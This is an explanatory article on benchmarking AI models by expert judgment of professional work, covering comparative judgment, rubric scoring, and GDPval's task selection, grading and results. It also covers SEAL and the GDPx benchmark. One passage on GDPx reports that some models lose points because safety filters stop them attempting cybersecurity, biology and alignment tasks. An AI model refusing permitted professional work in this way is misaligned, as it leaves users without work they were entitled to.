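# GDPval and Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards: comparing AI models by expert judgment of professional work

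## What comparative judgment is, and what the two projects do

Comparative judgment is a way of assessing work by deciding which of two pieces is better, without giving either a mark. A psychologist worked out its mathematics in the 1920s, exam researchers later applied it to school essays, and AI developers now use it on work that has no answer key, such as legal memos, spreadsheets and nursing care plans. In GDPval, a test that the AI developer OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals compare a model's finished work with a human professional's. Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, has ranked models on its SEAL leaderboards since May 2024.

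GDPval's main result comes from experts comparing pieces of work side by side. A high result means that they often liked the model's work at least as much as a professional's. Most of the current SEAL leaderboards instead score each model on its own, often against criteria that experts wrote and an AI model applies. A high place on SEAL's legal leaderboard, for example, means that the model's answers met a large share of a weighted checklist. People often cite the two projects as examples of one method, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers grade legal work, lists both under comparative judgment, though the term doesn't fit most of the current SEAL leaderboards.

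### Why a memo has no answer key

A legal memo can't be marked against an answer key the way an arithmetic paper can. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, that no key can list every acceptable text. Two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and both argue them well, and German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. The result in court doesn't settle which work was better either. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief may lose on bad facts, while a weak one may win because the law plainly favours that side.

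A reviewer can check whether the totals in a financial model add up, but must use judgment to decide whether the growth assumptions are reasonable and whether a colleague could follow the spreadsheet. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that its expert graders often considered structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness.

Experts who simply grade such work disagree a good deal. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a marking guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders who had the model solution marked each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for a script still differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

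### Three ways to grade the same memo

In an invented example, a company wants to leave its office lease early and receives two memos of advice. Both cite the clause that allows this and give the correct last day for notice. Memo A opens with its recommendation, while Memo B doesn't give one until page four and relies on a statute that does not apply. Neither mentions that the company loses its right to leave early if any rent is unpaid.

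In a pairwise comparison, a grader reads both memos and gives one verdict, which can be a win, a loss or a tie. Here memo A wins. A deliverable is the finished product that a task asks for, such as a memo, spreadsheet or slide deck, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer its deliverable. A model with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses has a win rate of 40% if only wins count and 50% if ties also count as successes, so readers need to know how ties were counted to interpret a win rate.

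A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a grader marks one piece of work on its own. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe the rubrics behind Scale AI's legal and finance leaderboards. For each question an expert wrote between 10 and 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave each a whole-number weight from −10 to +10. Weights of 8 and above go to points without which the answer fails; negative weights go to faults. An AI model then applies the criteria. An AI model that marks a rubric or gives a verdict in place of a person is a model judge. A short rubric on this pattern for the lease memos might look like this:

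| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the clause that lets the tenant leave | +9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gives the correct last day for notice | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Warns that unpaid rent defeats the right to leave | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| States the recommendation in the first paragraph | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relies on a statute that does not apply | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Total, out of a possible 28 | | 20 | 12 |

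Memo A scores 0.71 and memo B 0.43. The order is the same as in the pairwise verdict, but a reader can now see where each memo lost points and that neither warns about the rent. The reader can see that omission only because the rubric's author thought of the warning beforehand. If the author had also overlooked the unpaid rent, memo A would have scored 20 out of 20.

The remaining method is to apply a pass standard, judging whether the work is good enough to use. A supervising partner would send out neither memo, because the warning is missing and the client could lose its right to leave as a result. So memo A fails, even though it wins its comparison and earns 71% of the points. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a pass standard to freelance projects such as animation and architecture. Evaluators look at the AI deliverable alongside the one a paid human produced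 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI deliverable does at least as well as the human's by that standard. The team first tried detailed rubrics for each project but often found them insufficient, because a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still look unprofessional, particularly in design.

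### From Thurstone to school essays

*Comparative Judgement* (2023), a note by the English exam board AQA, uses height to illustrate the appeal of comparison. Few people can guess a stranger's height correctly, but almost everyone can tell which of two people is taller.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), turned that kind of verdict into measurement. He began with the fact that judges are inconsistent. Someone who sees the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone's explanation was that each sample produces an impression of quality that fluctuates around a most common value, and the judge picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. When two samples differ greatly in quality, the fluctuations hardly matter and the verdicts are nearly unanimous. When they are close, the verdicts split. The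 split therefore gives the distance between them:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the quality scale, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impression of each sample fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The term x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favour of sample 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. If the fluctuations are equal and independent for all samples, and their size is used as the unit of the scale, the law simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂. For example, if judges prefer sample 1 in 76 of 100 comparisons, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the samples lie about one unit apart. If the judgments split evenly, the samples lie at the same point.

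Thurstone recommended the short version only for "rather coarse scaling", but educational assessment relies on it, according to *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), a review of the arguments for the method. Researchers today usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's law and gives each competitor a single number for its strength.

Exam boards had long asked panels of examiners to judge scripts against a standard they held in mind. Pollitt and Elliott (2003), in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, describe a change in which the same examiners instead compare two scripts directly and say which shows more merit. One advantage is that an examiner's severity doesn't affect the result, because an examiner who would take five marks off every script still puts the scripts in the same order.

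The results looked very reliable, in the technical sense that most of the variation in scores reflected real differences between scripts rather than error. The 2022 review cites 16 exercises with reliabilities between .73 and .99, higher than rubric marking of essays usually achieves. This is partly because many judges read each script, whereas ordinary marking provides only one or two readings. Comparative judgment also saves less time than it seems to. In one study of primary-school writing, the faster half of the judges took 3 minutes 15 seconds per comparison, while marking a script analytically took an estimated 15 to 20 minutes. At that speed, ten comparisons per script take more than half an hour.

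Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed the original verdicts from 101 judging sessions, about three-quarters of them in education research. They conclude that ten comparisons for every item are generally sufficient. For forty essays, that means 400 comparisons in total, with each essay appearing in about twenty of them because every comparison involves two essays. An earlier analysis of 49 assessments counted appearances instead, and found that a reliability of .70 took 10 to 14 per item and .90 took 26 to 37.

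Kinnear and colleagues also advise researchers to aim for a reliability of .8 on the usual statistic, rather than the customary .7. They split the judges in each session into two random groups and scored the items separately from each group's judgments. When the statistic for one group exceeded .8, the two sets of scores correlated above .7 in 32 of 35 sessions. Software that chooses each new pair based on earlier judgments inflates the statistic, so a high figure from such a system is less trustworthy. A large number of judgments does not guarantee a stable scale. Three sessions in which lay people compared coffee, ice cream and pizza stayed below .8 even though each item appeared in more than a hundred comparisons, probably because tastes differ.

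Some of this may not carry over to professional work. A judge could take in Thurstone's samples almost at once. The 2022 review notes that a judge comparing long documents has to remember the first while reading the second, and may fall back on the internal standard that the method was supposed to replace. Comparing professional work also takes longer. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and at that rate the forty-item exercise above would take more than 400 hours of expert time.

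### A direct test on legal work

Yang and colleagues compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on the same legal tasks, using the same pool of practising attorneys. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, which the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble the work of large law firms, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer each at three deliberately different levels of quality. The attorneys then gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise verdicts. The pairwise verdicts matched the intended order of quality much more closely, averaging 0.908 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, while the rubric scores averaged 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

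The gap is large, though the design may have favoured comparison. Nagl observes that the prompts moved all aspects of quality up or down together, whereas real answers tend to be better on one issue and worse on another, a difference that a rubric can capture. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers either. Other evidence is less one-sided. In a study of four US law-school finals that Nagl reviews, model judges using the professor's rubric did no better when comparing answers in pairs than when scoring them one at a time.

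The case for pairwise comparison is good when the aim is to rank work, but much weaker when someone needs to know why one piece lost or whether it would be safe to use. Akyürek and colleagues call preference rankings coarse and hard to interpret, and Nagl objects that a bare preference comes with no reasons and no grade that would hold in a different group of candidates. He concludes that the method, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams.

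### The two projects in brief

The SEAL leaderboards are named after Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (Scale AI, 2024) announced rankings for coding, instruction following, mathematics and multilingual ability, with private prompts, vetted experts and a grading method chosen separately for each field. At launch, mathematics answers were marked right or wrong, while the other three rankings compared models with one another, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An early version of the Scale AI site showed percentages for mathematics and ratings around 1,000 for Spanish. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) announced in March 2026 a wider research group that extends SEAL's work. Scale Labs now publishes more than twenty benchmarks, most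 of them with a percentage score for each model. In October 2026 the leader on the legal board scored 61.56 out of 100 on PRBench's rubrics, and the leader on the Remote Labor Index had an automation rate of 21.25%. SEAL Showdown, a ranking introduced in September 2025, still uses votes. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries choose between answers.

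OpenAI runs GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The gold subset is 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, whose prompts and reference files are public. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), professionals from the same occupation compare a model's deliverable with the task writer's, without labels, and judge whether the model's is better, as good or worse. The result is a win rate against human professionals. At launch the best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons on the gold subset. Inter-rater agreement, the rate at which two graders of the same comparison reach the same verdict, was 71%, with half credit when only one of them called a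 tie.

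## Choosing the tasks: how GDPval samples professional work

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% against human professionals on the tasks OpenAI chose, but it could have scored quite differently on other tasks. OpenAI started with the largest sectors of the US economy, picked occupations within each, and hired people from those occupations to write tasks based on their own work.

### From nine sectors to 44 occupations

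OpenAI began with every sector that contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, and together they produce about 76% of GDP. Education and construction did not qualify, so GDPval has no tasks for teachers or construction managers. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute the cut-off to their budget and plan to add industries later.

OpenAI then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. Some of the assignments look odd, such as general and operations managers in retail, supervisors of office staff in health care, and customer service representatives in finance. GDPval's win rates by sector are therefore only a rough guide to how well models do each sector's work.

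Within each sector, OpenAI chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Total wages are the number of workers times their average pay, so a large occupation can outrank a better-paid one. In retail, supervisors of sales staff ($58 billion a year) rank above pharmacists ($45 billion). Retail has only four occupations on the list, which is why the total is 44 rather than 45.

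| Sector | Share of GDP | Total wages of the chosen occupations | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62bn | Property managers, $25bn | Concierges, $1.8bn |
| Government | 11.3% | $118bn | Compliance officers, $34bn | Recreation workers, $12bn |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199bn | Production supervisors, $51bn | Mechanical engineers, $32bn |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741bn | Software developers, $239bn | Project management specialists, $109bn |
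| Health care | 7.6% | $586bn | Registered nurses, $323bn | Medical secretaries, $38bn |
| Finance | 7.4% | $407bn | Financial managers, $148bn | Financial analysts, $40bn |
| Retail | 6.3% | $583bn | General managers, $477bn | Private detectives, $2.4bn |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | $259bn | Non-technical sales representatives, $103bn | Order clerks, $3.9bn |
| Information | 5.4% | $36bn | Producers and directors, $17bn | Film and video editors, $2.4bn |

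Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Wages helped determine which occupations were included, but each occupation has 30 tasks regardless of its wages. Concierges therefore count as much in the overall win rate as general managers, whose total wages are more than 250 times higher. The ten occupations in real estate and information account for about 3% of the wages but 23% of the tasks. Readers who want a wage-weighted win rate can calculate one from the win rates that Patwardhan and colleagues report for each occupation.

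### Which occupations count as digital

OpenAI used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to decide which occupations are mainly digital. The database lists each job's duties (called "tasks" in O\*NET). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each duty as either mainly digital or knowledge work, or mainly manual or physical work. An occupation qualified if duties in the first category made up at least 60% of the job by weight.

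The weights come from O\*NET's survey ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each duty is. OpenAI divided each rating by the top of its scale and averaged the three:

a = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

A duty's weight is its value of *a* divided by the sum of *a* over all the occupation's duties, so the weights add up to 100%. The occupation's digital score is the total weight of the duties labelled 1.

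Counter and rental clerks narrowly met the threshold. O\*NET lists 16 duties for them, with weights between 4.8% and 7.0%, and GPT-4o labelled ten of them digital, which gives a score of 63.9%. A plain count would have given 62.5%, so the result here depends much more on the labels than on the weighting. GPT-4o labelled advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. If it had labelled the advice manual too, the score would have dropped to 57.3% and the clerks would have missed the threshold.

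"Digital" in this rule means roughly "not manual", since answering the telephone also counts. Registered nurses score 81%, and lawyers and software developers score 100%. To check the measure, OpenAI compared its scores with a 2011 framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which rates how far each job relies on cognitive, routine and manual work. Occupations with more digital duties scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This reasonably supports the measure as a whole, but it can't settle borderline cases such as the clerks or recreation workers, who score 62.5%.

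### Who wrote the tasks, and who checked them

OpenAI recruited professionals by advertising on platforms such as LinkedIn and approaching people directly. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and a record of promotion, recognition and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted about 10% of them, including at least five people in every occupation. Those accepted had 14 years of experience on average, lived mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and earned at least $40 an hour.

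A model that matches one of the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks has matched someone who is, at least on paper, better than the average member of the occupation. The selection also limits the range of work. The wage and GDP-share data are American, and all the writers wrote in English, though some learned their jobs in other countries.

Each expert first wrote a practice task and revised it with an experienced reviewer. Real tasks then went through several checks:

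1. An OpenAI model flagged possible problems, such as a missing file, a task that did not belong to the occupation, or one that looked like five minutes of work. Writers could overrule it.
2. A general reviewer confirmed that the task met the project's requirements.
3. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided.
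4. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the project's standard.

Every task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. OpenAI recruited most of the reviewers from the best task writers.

Requiring that a colleague could do the task from the material provided makes sense for a test, because otherwise a model could fail for lack of information. But it also excludes a good deal of ordinary work, which often depends on knowing the client or remembering what went wrong last year. When experts later rated the instructions in the gold subset, they called 89% of the tasks well specified, meaning about as clear as instructions at work, and 8% underspecified.

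Experts also rated how representative the gold tasks are of their occupations, giving an average of 4.5 out of 5. This is encouraging, but they rated each task on its own. The task writers started from work they had done and matched it to O\*NET's duties afterwards, so the tasks are realistic examples, not a random sample of what a nurse or an accountant does in a month.

### How long the tasks take and what they are worth

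The tasks vary greatly in how long they take. Each task's writer estimated how long it would take a professional, and reviewers corrected estimates they thought were wrong. OpenAI then multiplied the hours by the occupation's median hourly wage to get a dollar value. This value is a labour cost, not an estimate of what the work would be worth to a client, and it is probably low for such experienced people.

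| | Gold subset (220 tasks) | Full set (1,320 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Time: mean | 9.5 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Time: median | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Time: longest task | 100 hours | 605 hours |
| Value: mean | $398 | $391 |
| Value: median | $175 | $147 |
| Value: highest | $4,114 | $32,029 |

A few very long tasks raise the means. The 605-hour task is about 15 weeks of full-time work and adds almost half an hour to the average of the full set. Half of the gold tasks take five hours or less, and a quarter take less than two and a half. The typical GDPval task is a little over half a day's work. This matters when people cite GDPval as evidence about long projects, particularly because Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates fell as tasks got longer.

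The paper is inconsistent about these figures. Its main text gives an average of seven hours per task. For the gold subset, its cost analysis gives 404 minutes and $361, while its table gives 9.49 hours and $398. The counts of reference files, the documents and data that come with a task, also conflict. The text gives a maximum of 17 per task in the gold subset and 38 in the full set, but the table gives 38 for the gold subset too. These discrepancies don't affect the win rates. The median is the safer single figure to quote for task length.

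### How much of the work the tasks cover

Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval covers most of O\*NET's work activities for its occupations. These activities are broad categories, such as getting information or working with computers, and the gold subset covers 26 of the 41, or 63%. It also involves 25 of O\*NET's 35 skills. It covers a much smaller share of the specific duties, 208 of 1,470, or 14%.

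Even the 1,470 duties are only part of the O\*NET database. The GDPval paper gives that number as O\*NET's total, but *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions people write for AI agents, counts 18,797. The smaller number is presumably the total for GDPval's own 44 occupations, or about 33 duties each. The gold subset has five public tasks per occupation, and although most tasks involve several duties, the subset covers fewer than five distinct duties per occupation on average. It can therefore support conclusions about office work in general better than conclusions about any single job.

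Other tests of AI agents are narrower still. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used an AI model to match tasks from 43 tests to O\*NET's categories, and two people checked a sample of the matches. GDPval's public tasks covered 47.8% of job families, such as management or law, and 58.5% of work activities, which is close to OpenAI's count. One other test equalled GDPval on job families, but none exceeded it on either measure. The 43 tests lean heavily towards computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management tasks made up 1.4% of the examples and legal tasks 0.3%, even though most of the work in both fields is digital.

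Wang and colleagues caution that a task can belong to a field and still be a simplified version of the work, without the context and intermediate steps that make it hard. This caution applies to their own figures too. They think the problem is smaller for tasks written by people, including GDPval's, than for tasks that software generates from templates.

### What the tasks leave out

GDPval excludes manual work by design. It also leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge (things experienced people know but have never written down), personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. GDPval could include a social worker's case report, for example, but not the conversation with the family. OpenAI told task writers not to submit confidential material, and the writers replaced any they did submit with realistic fiction.

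These exclusions affect some occupations more than others. An editor can do much of the job alone with a text, but a large part of a sales manager's or police supervisor's work is dealing with people. A high win rate in those occupations is evidence only about the remaining paperwork, which may be the part models do best.

The tasks are also one-shot. The model gets the whole request at the start and hands in a result. It can't ask the client questions or revise a draft after feedback. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and plans more interactive versions.

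To test how much the full briefing helps, OpenAI shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. It removed hints about where to find data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts when experts graded its work. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, it had particular trouble working out the missing context.

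The result is modest evidence that GDPval overstates models' ability by giving them the kind of briefing a good manager would write. OpenAI tested only one model, now more than a year old, on an earlier version of the gold subset, so the win rates can't be compared with the main results. Part of the drop may also come from the missing format instructions. The experiment also doesn't show how a human professional would have done with the same short brief, so a fairer test would give it to both.

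### GDPx: choosing the fields where AI may earn most

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, disagrees with how OpenAI chose its tasks and launched a rival test on 1 November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the strongest models bring a high return, rather than from the economy as a whole. They think a test meant to track those models should take its tasks from these sectors, and that selecting tasks by share of GDP or from O\*NET is a mistake.

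GDPx covers 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (AI doing AI research). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate are the two largest of GDPval's nine sectors.

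The test's own site, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, lists 206 tasks, about 19 per field, from 14 specialist companies. Three companies worked on chip design and two on materials science. Each of the other nine fields depends on a single supplier, so one company's idea of a good legal task, for example, shapes the whole legal score.

The tasks are very hard. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12.0%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by late November the new GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. These low scores can't be compared with GDPval's win rates as a measure of how much valuable work AI can do, because SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that current models mostly fail, which leave room to tell future models apart. Easier or harder tasks in the same fields would give different percentages.

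Two other features make the scores harder to interpret. In law and finance, a task normally counts as solved or failed, and at launch almost every model scored zero in both fields, so the main ranking could not distinguish a nearly correct answer from a useless one. Some models also lose points in cybersecurity, biology and alignment because safety filters stop them from attempting the task. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both versions defensible. A buyer who needs help with cybersecurity should count a refusal as a failure, while someone interested in what the model can do would prefer to exclude it.

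GDPval's own figures partly support the complaint about GDP shares. Real estate has the largest share of GDP among the nine sectors, but its five occupations earn only about 2% of the $3 trillion. GDPval also dates from a time when agents that use software tools to work through long jobs were much less developed, and Kan and colleagues consider it badly inadequate for today's strongest models. They concede that it is still the most popular general test in developers' announcements of new models.

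GDPval has the advantage that anyone can look up the government statistics behind its list of occupations and dispute the thresholds. GDPx's list depends on a forecast of where the money will be, which could be wrong, and it leaves out most of the people whose work AI might change. GDPx is the better guide to which of the newest models is strongest on very difficult technical work, but GDPval is much better for judging how models do on ordinary office work, although its tasks come with unusually good instructions.

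*JobBench* (2026) selects the work that experts say they most want to hand over to AI. It objects that GDPval and similar tests, by choosing work for its economic value, frame AI as a replacement for people. JobBench's approach would suit an employer who is deciding where to introduce AI first, though mistakes in the work people want to hand over could still have serious consequences.

An organisation with a particular use in mind can avoid much of this argument by drawing tasks at random from its own recent work. OpenAI's review steps are worth copying, especially the check by a second person from the same occupation. But the requests should keep their original wording, even when it is vague, and each type of work should appear about as often as it does in practice.

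## Having experts compare the work: GDPval's grading and results

Every win rate in the original GDPval paper is a tally of verdicts from experts who compared the models' deliverables with the task writers'.

### One comparison from start to finish

Patwardhan and colleagues illustrate the grading with a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. New and prospective members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home, and the concierges handle their reservations. The task is to write up the reservation procedure as a PDF for the rest of the team, using two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots. The PDF should be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for print and screen.

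A comparison on this task runs roughly as follows:

1. The model receives the request and the two Word files and produces its PDF. The professional who wrote the task has already made one.
2. OpenAI removes any model name from the file names but changes nothing inside the files.
3. Another experienced concierge receives the request, the Word files and the two unlabelled PDFs.
4. This grader decides which PDF better fulfils the request, or calls a tie, and writes down the reasons.
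5. OpenAI records 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie.

Graders needed the same minimum experience as the task writers and completed a questionnaire specific to their occupation. OpenAI staff monitored how long they took, and reviewers flagged careless submissions. The graders' pay did not depend on which side won, and Patwardhan and colleagues did none of the grading.

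Graders took 109 minutes on average to review a task for the first time. Later comparisons on the same task were presumably quicker, since graders already knew the reference files.

For each of the 220 gold tasks, every model produced three deliverables, and three graders compared each one with the human's. That makes nine comparisons per task, 1,980 per model, and 13,860 for the seven models in the first round. At an hour each, the comparisons would take one person about seven years of full-time work. They would cost more than $550,000 at the project's minimum rate of $40 an hour, so few organisations could repeat the grading at that scale.

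Each model produces three deliverables per task because it may do the task well once and badly the next time. Three experts grade each deliverable because experts differ. But each task has only one human deliverable, so if the professional did a poor job, every model benefits in all nine of its comparisons.

The professional also had an advantage because they had based the task on their own earlier work. A second professional who saw only the prompt and the files might well lose to the first more than half the time. OpenAI did not run that comparison, so nobody knows how an equally qualified person new to the task would score. That score would be a better baseline for the models than 50%, and collecting it for even a few dozen tasks would help.

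### Why the blinding was incomplete

GDPval's graders could sometimes tell which of the two deliverables was which, although the grading was meant to be blind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, describes it that way. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because they did not want to alter the work they were testing.

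Graders probably had other clues about which deliverable was the human's. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares, which graders would recognise after seeing a few. Some graders also seem to have judged the same task several times. If the human deliverable stayed the same while the model's changed, they could have identified the human one because they had seen it before.

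It's hard to say which way this pushed the scores. A grader who distrusts AI might mark down work that looks machine-made, while another might be impressed that a machine made it. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report how often graders could identify the human's work.

Anyone running a similar evaluation can easily check whether the blinding worked by asking each grader, after the verdict, which deliverable came from a person. If the guesses are right about half the time, it worked. If they are usually right, the win rates should be read with more caution, although some correct guesses are unavoidable because a model's worst work is also the easiest to recognise as a model's.

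### How often two graders agreed

The measure of agreement uses the same scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. If H₁ and H₂ are two graders' scores for the same deliverable, their agreement is

A = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Each pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Three graders make three pairs, so if two prefer the model and the third calls a tie, the pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the deliverable's agreement is their average, 0.67. Averaged over all the deliverables, agreement was 70.8%.

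If there are no ties, three graders either all agree, which gives an agreement score of 1, or split two to one, which gives one third. An average of 70.8% then means that they were unanimous on about 56% of deliverables. Graders choosing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time.

How good 70.8% is depends on how often graders would agree by chance. Suppose a model wins a share *p* of its comparisons, and two graders each favour it with that probability whatever the deliverable looks like. Leaving ties aside, they both favour the model with probability p² and both favour the human with probability (1 − p)², so their expected agreement is

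p² + (1 − p)²

For a model that wins half the time, this is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, which gives 0.016 + 0.766, or 78%. Two people who ignored the work but knew that GPT-4o usually loses would therefore agree more often than GDPval's experts did on average.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
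| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% |

Raw agreement therefore tends to look best for weak models. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on less capable models, which they attribute to the models' work being easier to tell from a human's and graders being less likely to prefer it. The second reason is largely the chance effect. The formula is symmetrical, so agreement should also look better for very strong models. At a win rate of 85%, chance alone gives about 74% agreement.

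A common correction is to measure how far the graders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. Chance agreement averages 59% over the five models in the table, so a result of 70.8% covers less than a third of that distance. It would cover 42% if chance agreement were 50%. This is only a rough estimate, because the 70.8% also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which aren't in the table. The experts clearly did better than chance, though by less than one might assume from the raw agreement rate.

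Patwardhan and colleagues thought the standard statistics that make this correction, such as Cohen's kappa, were less directly applicable because their scores are ordered, with a tie ranking between a win and a loss. This isn't a strong reason to leave them out, since both kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have versions for ordered categories. A new evaluation should publish one of these statistics for each model, next to the raw figure.

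Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate. One accountant may care most about a clear summary and another about being able to trace every number. In a follow-up, other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about a deliverable. Over 1,980 verdicts, random differences between graders mostly cancel out, but a preference that most graders share, such as for attractive layouts, does not.

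### GDPval scores from 2025 to 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round, but OpenAI's models had improved steadily, from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a tool for running code. It ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' public apps, which it expected to bring out their best performance. The first results therefore compare products with their tools as much as the underlying models.

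Later scores come from OpenAI's announcements of new models.

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% | Human experts |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | Human experts |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | Human experts |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | Human experts |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not stated |
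| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No figure | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No figure | – |

The largest jump came in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) described GPT-5.2 Thinking as the company's first model to perform at or above the level of human experts, and said the verdicts came from "expert human judges".

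Part of that jump may come from better tools, since OpenAI noted that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 70.9% early in 2026 using "custom skills similar to those used for our previous GDPval results", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*. Skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that a model can load for a particular kind of work. They are part of the agent harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and repeated turns to work on a task. A GDPval score measures a model together with its harness, so someone who uses the model without the same skills and tools may get worse work from it.

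The next jump, to 83.0%, is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* says that GPT-5.4 ran at a slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Neither *Introducing GPT‑5.4* nor OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) names the graders. They may have been experts again, since the GDPval paper recommends human comparison and treats OpenAI's automated grader only as a stand-in. But readers can't confirm this or tell whether the same people graded each generation.

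Differences of one to three points in these tables probably mean little. OpenAI sells the Pro versions as its most capable, yet both GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly below the ordinary versions. The rise from about 40% to more than 80% is too large to dismiss this way, even if harnesses and effort settings account for some of it.

#### What happens to the ties

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published the results in three ways, which shows how much depends on the treatment of ties.

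| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

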